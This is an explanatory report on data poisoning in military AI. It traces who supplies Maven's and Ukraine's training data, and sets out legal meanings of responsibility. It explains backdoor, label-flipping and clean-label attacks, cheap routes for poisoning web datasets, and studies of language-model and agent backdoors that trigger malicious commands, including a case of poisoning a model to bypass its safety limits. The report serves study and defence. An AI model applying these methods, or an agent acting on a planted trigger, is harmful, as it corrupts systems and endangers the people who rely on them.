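# Data poisoning in military AI systems and who is responsible for corrupted training data

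## Who supplies the data in a military AI system, and what "responsible" can mean

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from or operates on, so that the system behaves wrongly. An attacker does not need to break into the system, because false examples, or true examples with false labels, take effect once someone else feeds them to the model.

Armed forces now use AI models for jobs such as identifying vehicles in drone video. These models learn what a tank looks like from statistical regularities in their training data, rather than from written rules. Training data consists of many labelled examples, including those used for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task. A system in service also processes operational data, meaning sensor feeds, reports and databases, some of which may later be used for training. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson,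 the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, warned that an enemy might target this data, as Breaking Defense reported in *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She did not think the Army's data was poisoned at the time, and she was less worried about chatbots than about the ordinary algorithms that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle. She added that the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to run a secure machine-learning pipeline that keeps updating, and hardly any had an answer.

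Training data can be bad by accident. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe a target-recognition system that the US Air Force tested in 2021. It detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time. The test footage came from a different angle than the footage the system had learned from, and no enemy was involved. Poisoning differs from error in intent, which the data does not show. A truck labelled "tank" looks the same whether the annotator was tired or bribed.

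An enemy can also fool a model trained on clean data, for instance by painting a vehicle with a pattern that confuses it. The camera image is accurate, but the model misreads it. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats the two problems separately. It describes poisoning as a danger to stored data, and deceptive inputs as a tool testers use to find a model's weak points. The two are harder to tell apart when the poisoner has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. A painted marking can be a trigger, so an investigator who has only the last image before a strike could not tell whether the enemy fooled a sound model or had corrupted it a year earlier. Very different people would come under suspicion in each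 case.

### From the camera to the strike

CIGI lists eleven data practices, from collection and cleaning to archiving and deletion, and mentions poisoning under storage. That is too narrow for a military system, because different organisations handle the data at different stages and any of them can let bad data in. The public record on Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sift drone and satellite footage with AI, is detailed enough to show who does what.

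The military collects much of the data itself, through drones, satellites, radar and infrared sensors. But Toh and Ayoub also list mobile-phone locations and social media analysis among Maven's sources. They find that a growing share of the information the Pentagon wants for AI analysis comes from commercial brokers, who harvest it from apps, advertisers and cars, so the government is already buying other people's data before any contractor trains a model.

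Someone then has to label the data. In the best-known case, in October 2017, Google, then a Maven partner, sent raw overhead images and instructions to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a company that split work into tiny online tasks for people around the world. The Intercept (2019), which had obtained internal emails, reported that these workers did the initial labelling from which Google's program learned to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. An account executive at the firm confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The firm had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as in the United States.

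The Intercept did not establish which countries' workers handled the Maven images, and it reported no sabotage. The customer's anonymity may have given some protection, because workers who did not know who the customer was had little reason to mislabel a building deliberately. That protection would have ended once a worker guessed what the images were for.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has taken over Maven's imagery work, now buys labelling directly. In 2025 it gave Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up, a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The company also sells a library of labelled drone footage from Ukraine to approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries, including the United States. Its chief executive did not tell DefenseScoop where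 the footage came from. Buyers may well learn more under contract, but the public has no provenance record showing where the footage came from, who handled it and what they changed.

The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model. Maven has had more than one. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the NGA handled production of the computer-vision models, so the state was partly its own developer, while the AI company Anthropic supplied the large language model. Language models learn from web text, books and code, which nobody collected for a particular weapon. The developer can also change while the rest of the system stays in place. In 2026, during a dispute over how it could use Anthropic's model, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk,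 which required Pentagon vendors to remove the model from their military products. Anthropic went to court over the designation.

Fine-tuning may soon bring in data that the developer can hardly look at. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports, which the models could until then process but not be trained on. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a copy of the model and the secret data would be brought together in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite imagery, would come first. These details all come from one unnamed official who spoke to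 MIT Technology Review; Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays the same report and so does not confirm it independently. If the plan goes ahead, it will be an extreme form of government-furnished data, meaning data that the government customer supplies to a contractor for training or testing. The company would be answerable for a model trained on data it did not choose and mostly could not inspect.

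The integrator is the contractor that builds the model into a larger military system and connects the data feeds. Palantir is the integrator for the Maven Smart System, the software through which commanders use Maven's output. Toh (2025) notes in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army. The Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract by $795 million in May 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Palantir has also shown the system taking in detections from an outside AI model and passing them to its own AI agents for analysis, which means the agents receive any mistake the outside model makes as data.

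The next party is the government customer, the defence ministry or armed service that buys, approves and fields the system. Every US combatant command uses Maven, and in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered long-term funding for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The customer's personnel check the labels that the AI puts on objects, and their corrections would be natural material for retraining, which turns operational data back into training data. Swanson's worry about algorithms that keep learning in the field applies here, because by then the model has already passed any required tests.

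### An ally as supplier

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister opened the country's battlefield footage to allies and companies that want to train drone software, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. The platform for sharing it, Avengers AI Labs, holds some 5 million annotated frames. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and new ones keep arriving, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says its own detector, trained on these frames, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets.

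Germany secured access to DELTA data in April, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Britain signed an agreement covering Avengers AI Labs on 24 August. The British government's press release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, describes modest pilot projects on fibre-optic cables that sense intruders at military bases and on low-power chips for drones. But a defence source told the trade publication Janes that the UK was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions", as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses.

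A British developer that trained a recogniser on those frames would be relying on a supplier outside its own government's procurement contract. The supplier does contract with some users, since Ukrainian companies sign licences directly with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. According to the ministry, applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no presence in occupied territory and no sanctions against them. These conditions protect Ukraine from the users of its data. The ministry's summary gives users no similar assurance about the frames, though the full terms, which are in a cabinet resolution, may include one.

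British companies also work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) explain this restriction as a bargaining tactic, since partners who cannot take the videos away have to keep coming back. The restriction also makes errors harder to investigate, which they do not discuss. A developer leaves without the training data, so if its model later misidentifies trucks, it will have to ask Kyiv for the frames.

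Steckler and Winter-Levy report, however, that operators with combat experience annotate the data and that a single centre in the ministry controls access. This is very different from using crowd workers who did not know what they were labelling. Even so, the frames show enemy equipment, and the enemy can change how that equipment looks.

### The vehicle recogniser

In a hypothetical case involving all these parties, a developer trains an image model on 100,000 labelled pictures of vehicles. An integrator connects the model to a targeting-support system, which shows operators where military vehicles appear to be, and a government deploys the system. An adversary has planted 300 poisoned images in the training set (0.3 per cent of the total), in which trucks with a certain marking are labelled "armoured vehicle". The model learns to classify any truck with that marking as an armoured vehicle.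 It classifies other trucks normally, so a test without marked trucks does not reveal the problem. In the field, the model misidentifies a marked truck, and a strike on it kills the civilians inside.

The 300 images can enter by one of three routes:

- (a) They are in open data that the developer gathered, say from public websites and image collections. The developer chose the source, and neither the integrator nor the government handled the pictures.
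- (b) They are in government-furnished footage. The developer trained on what its customer gave it and, if the footage was secret, may not have been free to examine it.
- (c) They are in field data that the integrator used for retraining. The developer delivered a clean model and the government approved a clean model. Any weapons review, the legal examination that a state makes of a new weapon before using it, looked at a version without the backdoor.

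The adversary, the marking and the deaths are the same in each case, but the cases differ in who held the images and who could have looked at them. Images from an ally would fall between (a) and (b), because the government arranged the access but another state collected and labelled them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about such a case often misunderstand one another because "responsible" can mean at least four things. One is having a duty to prevent, which means taking reasonable steps to keep corrupted data out. Someone can breach this duty even if no strike ever goes wrong. Section 1513 of the US defence policy bill of December 2025 puts such a duty on the Pentagon. As Toh describes it, the section requires a framework for dealing with risks that include tampering with training data. A developer's contractual promise to screen its sources would be another example.

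Liability to pay is a legal obligation to compensate someone after harm has occurred. It doesn't require blame, since a company can agree by contract to cover losses it did nothing to cause. Victims can also be paid when nobody is liable. Toh and Ayoub write that civilian victims of US military action generally have little recourse and depend on an ad hoc system of compensation. A family in the vehicle recogniser case might receive such a payment even if no court or ministry had found that anyone owed it.

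A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and make reparation. Here, this could apply to the state that carried out the strike and to whoever planted the images, if that was also a state. A private developer is not responsible in this sense, however careless it was, although its conduct may count as a state's in some circumstances.

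Criminal guilt belongs to individuals and usually depends on what the person knew or intended. An operator who honestly believed the label on the screen is hard to convict of attacking civilians. The officer who ordered the poisoning may be easier to convict, if someone can identify and arrest him. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to control subordinates, but only if the subordinates commit crimes, and in this case they may not have committed any.

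The Pentagon's rules do little to establish which party is responsible in which sense. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, does not settle who is accountable when a weapon it covers causes unlawful harm, and Toh and Ayoub argue that it needs guidance on dividing responsibility between operators, commanders and commercial developers. A recogniser that only suggests targets may not fall under the directive, and seems to come instead under a 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which does not specify how agencies should remedy the harm their systems cause. On route (b), then, a government office may have had the duty to check the footage, the treasury may pay the family, the adversary's state may have broken international law, and a prosecutor may find nobody within reach to charge.

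## How training and operational data are poisoned

The vehicle recogniser learned a false rule about marked trucks from 0.3 per cent of its training images but stayed accurate on everything else. Both results follow from the way models learn.

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each training example, a program compares the network's output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the two. It then adjusts the weights to bring down the average loss over the whole training set, and repeats this many times. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the average for a partly poisoned set as a sum of two parts. If a fraction ε of the examples comes from an adversary, training minimises

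(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on poisoned examples).

For the vehicle recogniser, ε is 0.003, so the clean images make up 99.7 per cent of the average. They would outweigh the poisoned images if the two conflicted, but the marking prevents the conflict.

Suppose that 20,000 of the clean images show trucks, none of them marked. If the adversary had labelled 300 unmarked trucks "armoured vehicle", those images would be hard to tell from the other 20,000. The usual classification loss is lowest when the model's output for indistinguishable images matches the proportions of their labels. Here that means a probability of about 1.5 per cent for "armoured vehicle", so the model would go on classifying trucks as trucks. When the 300 trucks carry a marking, however, the model can distinguish them from the clean ones. Once it links the marking to the label "armoured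 vehicle", the loss on the 300 images falls towards zero, and the loss on the clean images doesn't rise because no clean truck has the marking.

By the same arithmetic, adding 300 correctly labelled pictures of marked trucks would cut the proportion of marked pictures with false labels from 100 per cent to 50, but a million more pictures of unmarked vehicles would not change it. This is idealised, since a real network also has to learn the marking within a limited number of training steps.

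Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated exactly how backdoor poisoning affects a very small model, a single artificial neuron that separates two clouds of points. They found that accuracy on clean data changes only slightly, with the square of the poisoned fraction, because to a first approximation the poison lowers accuracy on one class about as much as it raises accuracy on the other. They also found that an adversary with 100 times fewer poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model has fixed features, but only about three times as strong if it learns its own features, as modern networks do. In their experiments on standard sets of small images, feature learning also lowered the trigger strength required. Drone footage is much messier than two clouds of points, so the exact ratios may not carry over. But the result suggests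 that the ability to learn new visual features, which makes a recogniser useful, also makes a faint marking easier to learn.

### Four kinds of poisoned training data

In label flipping, the adversary changes the labels on training pictures but not the pictures themselves. A bribed annotator or an intruder who can edit the label file can do this. Flipped labels on ordinary pictures contradict the clean labels on similar ones, so the adversary needs many of them, and the damage is noticeable. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that label flipping visibly lowered performance in ordinary tests. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, cite an earlier experiment on a model that many users trained jointly, in which an attacker who poisoned 10 per cent of the data could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99 per cent of the time.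 They doubt that anyone would deploy such a model, because testing it on a validation set, labelled examples held back from training, would expose the problem.

A backdoor avoids this by confining the error to inputs that contain the trigger. In the usual version, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls dirty-label, the adversary adds the trigger to a picture and gives it a false label, so he must either control both the pictures and their labels or be able to submit pictures he has already labeled. Researchers judge the result by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the adversary's chosen output, and by accuracy on clean inputs.

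*BadNets* brought the idea to wide attention. Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and planted a backdoor that made it classify a stop sign with a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 per cent. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a purchased model. The backdoor survived, and the trigger reduced accuracy by an average of 25 per cent. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned examples, but in their scenario the attacker ran the training and could change any part of it. *BadNets* therefore left open how much an outsider could achieve by planting data.

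Later experiments have repeated the pattern many times. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, backdoors in small image classifiers worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, a drop that occurred when 20 per cent of the data was poisoned. A military backdoor could also have the opposite effect to the one in the vehicle recogniser. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn of autonomous weapons that learn to spare any target displaying a certain marking.

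In clean-label poisoning, the adversary supplies images that an honest annotator then labels correctly, but the images contain a misleading correlation. If a marking appears on many of the armoured vehicles in the training set and on nothing else, the model may learn to treat the marking as evidence of armour, and may then classify a marked truck as armoured. An army that paints a recognition mark on its own tanks could produce the same correlation by accident. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans, and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They found that an attacker can potentially exploit natural trojans just like planted ones.

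A clean-label poisoned picture probably influences the model less than a falsely labelled one. The model can already recognise a real armoured vehicle by its shape, so relying on the marking as well reduces its training loss only slightly. But a reviewer who compares the pictures with their labels will find nothing wrong.

Untargeted degradation is meant to make the model worse in general, and it requires access to a substantial part of the data. Halder and colleagues studied it by corrupting a known share of the text on which they trained language models, and they had to use larger shares than backdoor studies do. Standard theory predicts that small doses do very little. Clean training ends near a minimum of the loss, and poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to the poisoned share. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison should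 quadruple the damage. In their models, the damage instead grew as a fractional power of the poisoned share, and the exponent changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in the data.

Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" to mean untargeted degradation, which they consider fairly easy to notice through routine performance monitoring. But monitoring reveals only the failure, not its cause. A sabotaged recogniser would look much like the Air Force system that failed because the camera angle changed.

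### Getting poison into public data

Most early research assumed that the adversary could alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider with little money could do it.

The first, split-view poisoning, is possible because maintainers often distribute large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, for reasons of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Developers download the pictures later, sometimes years later. By then some domains have expired, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and calculated that $1,000 would buy control over at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Older lists were more exposed. For $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M,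 about 40,000 images. The buyer can't change the captions, but putting a new picture under an old caption may still create a mislabelled example.

The second method, frontrunning, works on sites such as Wikipedia, where volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average. Wikipedia's official snapshot, which many developers use for training, copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the false text would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers had removed it from the site.

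Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a recorded fingerprint. These checks detect a picture that someone has swapped, but not one that was already false when the maintainer added it to the list.

In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, but the episode at least suggests that one person without inside access can poison a model's training data. Governments have probably noticed this possibility. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, a 2025 post from the Lieber Institute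 at West Point, the US military academy, urges the United States to covertly poison its adversaries' military training data.

Developers filter the web text they collect, so text planted on a website may never reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. The paper applies this method to public discussion sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page, and concludes that attackers could feasibly use them to poison pretraining data.

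All of this concerns route (a) in the vehicle recogniser case, where the developer gathers open data. Government footage isn't hosted on expired domains, so corrupting it requires an insider, a break-in, or some influence over what the cameras film.

### How few examples are enough

Researchers long measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safer. One earlier study showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the training text could plant backdoors. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, planting that share would be impractical.

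Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, and describe their experiments as the largest of their kind up to then. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training set had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

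A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a noticeable success.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

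Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface produced a similar result. The fine-tuned Llama model behaved normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests stayed close to those of an unpoisoned version.

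These results have limits. Gibberish and language switching are easy behaviours to learn and measure, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they do not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

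Research published in 2026 supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to use its software tools secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for a small add-on to an existing model, with a success rate of about 50 per cent at 19 poisoned examples and above 90 per cent at 23. *SilentCall* also reports that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger, which gives the attack away.

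Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. One trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there.

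After all the clean training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts containing the ordinary path and 10.5 per cent of those containing the odd string. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the chance on a single attempt is lower. The ordinary path succeeded less often on smaller models, at 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and general ability after pretraining was practically the same as a clean model's.

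Poisoned documents that stated the false rule as fact in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it (92.7 against 3.2 per cent for the ordinary path). Such documents are also harder for anyone filtering training data to spot.

When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, however, the odd string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in an experiment they ran once. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish. The two results don't conflict, but they show that 250 is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together. They were also planting a more complicated behaviour, which had to survive much more training on clean data.

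The figure of 250 documents also cannot be converted into a number of images, because a document of about 1,700 tokens that teaches a language model to write gibberish has no obvious equivalent in labelled photographs. Its resemblance to the vehicle recogniser's 300 images is a coincidence. The warning against relying on volume does apply to image models. If the clean images contain nothing that contradicts the poison, a developer with a million of them is not ten times safer than one with 100,000.

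Retraining a purchased model on a government's own clean data may not remove a backdoor. The backdoor in *BadNets* survived retraining on Swedish traffic signs, and the ones in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of clean training. Clean training can help, since Souly and colleagues found that it weakened backdoors, but none of these experiments shows how much is needed to remove one reliably.

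### False data in a system already in use

A finished model computes its output from its weights and the input it receives. Poisoned training data changes the weights, so the fault remains wherever the model is used. False operational data changes the input, which can make the output wrong but leaves the weights unchanged unless someone later uses that data for training. In principle, removing the false item from the input can distinguish the two. If the model then gives the right answer, its weights are probably sound.

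Specialists do not all use "poisoning" for both training and operational data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists data poisoning separately from evasion, the use of inputs that a model misreads. It classes poisoned document stores under prompt injection, in which text in the input works as an instruction to a language model. The distinction helps engineers, because the attacks need different remedies, but the people under a strike cannot see it. A military database can pass on a planted falsehood just as a training set can.

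Decoys and spoofed signals are the oldest form of data poisoning. A camera accurately records an inflatable tank, or a receiver picks up a false radio transmission, and the system adds a tank or a ship to its database. The model's weights do not change, but the false entry can spread because other software, such as Palantir's AI agents, may treat it as fact.

Modern targeting systems give such entries more influence. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the air campaign that began in February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That pace leaves little time to trace each record to the sensor or report it came from.

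Planted open-source reports need even less access, since the adversary only has to publish something that the system will collect. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which pushes militaries to combine their own sensors and intelligence with commercial and public sources. It recounts how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as a danger of mixing sources and does not blame an adversary. An adversary could use forged documents or synthetic images, which AI has made cheap to produce, to cause such a confrontation deliberately. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort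 Conflicts* (2026), an article promoting an intelligence conference, describes adversaries spreading realistic fake images and videos on a large scale.

Attackers can also target language models through retrieval, in which a model draws on documents from a database as well as its training to answer a question. If an adversary plants a false report about a bridge or a convoy in that database, the model may repeat it whenever a search returns it. The model is working as intended, and deleting the report solves the problem. An agent's long-term memory is harder to clean, because the agent stores notes from earlier tasks and reads them again later. One false document can affect many later answers through the notes the agent made from it, even though the model's weights stay the same. Hu and colleagues cite research in which attackers poisoned such memories.

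Operational data can also set off a backdoor already in the model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker first poisons the training text, then later triggers the backdoor by placing the odd string in a message or log that the agent will read. Deleting the message would stop that one failure but leave the backdoor in place.

Operational data alters the model itself only when it is reused for retraining. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat periodic fine-tuning on data from daily operation as a normal part of an AI system's design. The danger predates modern AI. Gu and colleagues describe research on Autograph, a security program that generated and kept updating rules for recognising malicious network traffic. Without needing access to the program or its files, an attacker could send traffic that led it to adopt rules matching harmless traffic, so that it blocked legitimate users.

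An enemy whose vehicles appear in drone footage has the same kind of access. The effect depends largely on who supplies the labels. If an analyst recognises a decoy and labels it as one, retraining makes the system better at spotting decoys. If the system's own output becomes the label, or a tired analyst approves it without looking closely, any mistake enters the training set as a correct label. On route (c) in the vehicle recogniser case, 300 mislabelled frames with the same marking would be enough to poison the model. Deleting the frames after training would not repair the model, because its weights would already have changed. The integrator would have to identify the mislabelled frames, then either return to an earlier version of the model or retrain without them.

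## What poisoned data does to reliability in battlefield use

At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues ran a rare test on pictures of military vehicles. They found that a backdoor was much harder to plant than assumed in the vehicle recogniser case (*AutoDetect*, 2025).

Public image sets of military vehicles are scarce, so the researchers built their own, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They used it to fine-tune two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Most poisoning research attacks classifiers, which only have to name what is in a picture. An object detector must also find each object and draw a box around it, so an attacker can make it fail in more ways. It may give the wrong name, put the box in the wrong place, report objects that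 aren't there or miss real ones.

The attack was a version of BadDet, an earlier method for planting backdoors in object detectors. The researchers blended a small colourful square (a patch) into the top left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They wanted the detector to label cars and tanks as military trucks whenever the patch appeared. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and the ranges below cover all nine. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or mislabels them.

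| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

In its most successful run, the attack worked about half the time, but the F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop any competent acceptance test would show. Patch size made no consistent difference. The detectors also labelled many objects in clean images as military trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than in patched images. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels, not the patch, caused most of the errors. If so, the attack mainly reproduced label flipping, and the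 models never properly learned the trigger.

This is evidence against assuming that 300 poisoned images would be enough. The weakest attack poisoned a fifth of MilCivVeh, which is fewer than 300 images but roughly as many as in the vehicle recogniser case, and it achieved very little. But the TNO patch sat in a corner of the picture, whereas the marking in the vehicle recogniser case is on the truck itself, among the features that the model uses to classify it. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the original BadDet attack also used the corner and, with 30 per cent of the images poisoned, succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time on one standard set of everyday photographs and 48.5 per cent on another. The small size of MilCivVeh may matter too. Liezenga and colleagues call attacks on object detectors underdeveloped, and warn of much greater risks if someone adapts the stealthier attacks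 that already work on classifiers. The vehicle recogniser case is plausible, but their experiment does not confirm it.

### Screening training images for patches

The TNO team also built AutoDetect, a tool that looks for patches in images before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and artificial patches badly. AutoDetect measures the error at each pixel, averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel square, and keeps the highest average in the picture. It flags the image if that value is above a chosen percentile, such as the 95th, of the averages from a small set of clean pictures.

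To test the tool, the researchers copied every test picture and added a 25-pixel patch at a random place on the copy, giving equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on MilCivVeh and 0.965 and 0.970 on the two standard sets of everyday photographs. PAD, an existing tool for locating patches, reached 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the other two sets. Tools from factory inspection, which look for defects in nearly identical products, mostly did little better than guessing.

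Only 0.3 per cent of the images in the vehicle recogniser case are poisoned, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. AutoDetect judged 95 per cent of the pictures correctly on one of the standard sets. If it did equally well on the clean and the poisoned images in the vehicle recogniser's training set, it would flag 285 of the 300 poisoned images and 4,985 of the 99,700 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 18 would be real. Checking the 5,270 flagged images by hand would still be much quicker than checking all 100,000.

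AutoDetect barely detected patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. In Liezenga and colleagues' attack on YOLOv10 with 30 per cent poisoned data, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, at 39.4 per cent, although they doubt that such small patches affect a model enough to be worth detecting. If the false labels caused those errors, an attacker could leave out the patch, and AutoDetect would have nothing to detect.

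The researchers also added every patch by computer, and they do not know whether a physical patch on a real vehicle would have the same effect on a detector or AutoDetect. Most pictures in MilCivVeh show vehicles from the ground, although many military uses need a view from the air. The team did not test whether removing the flagged images would have stopped the attack.

### Why an acceptance test misses a backdoor

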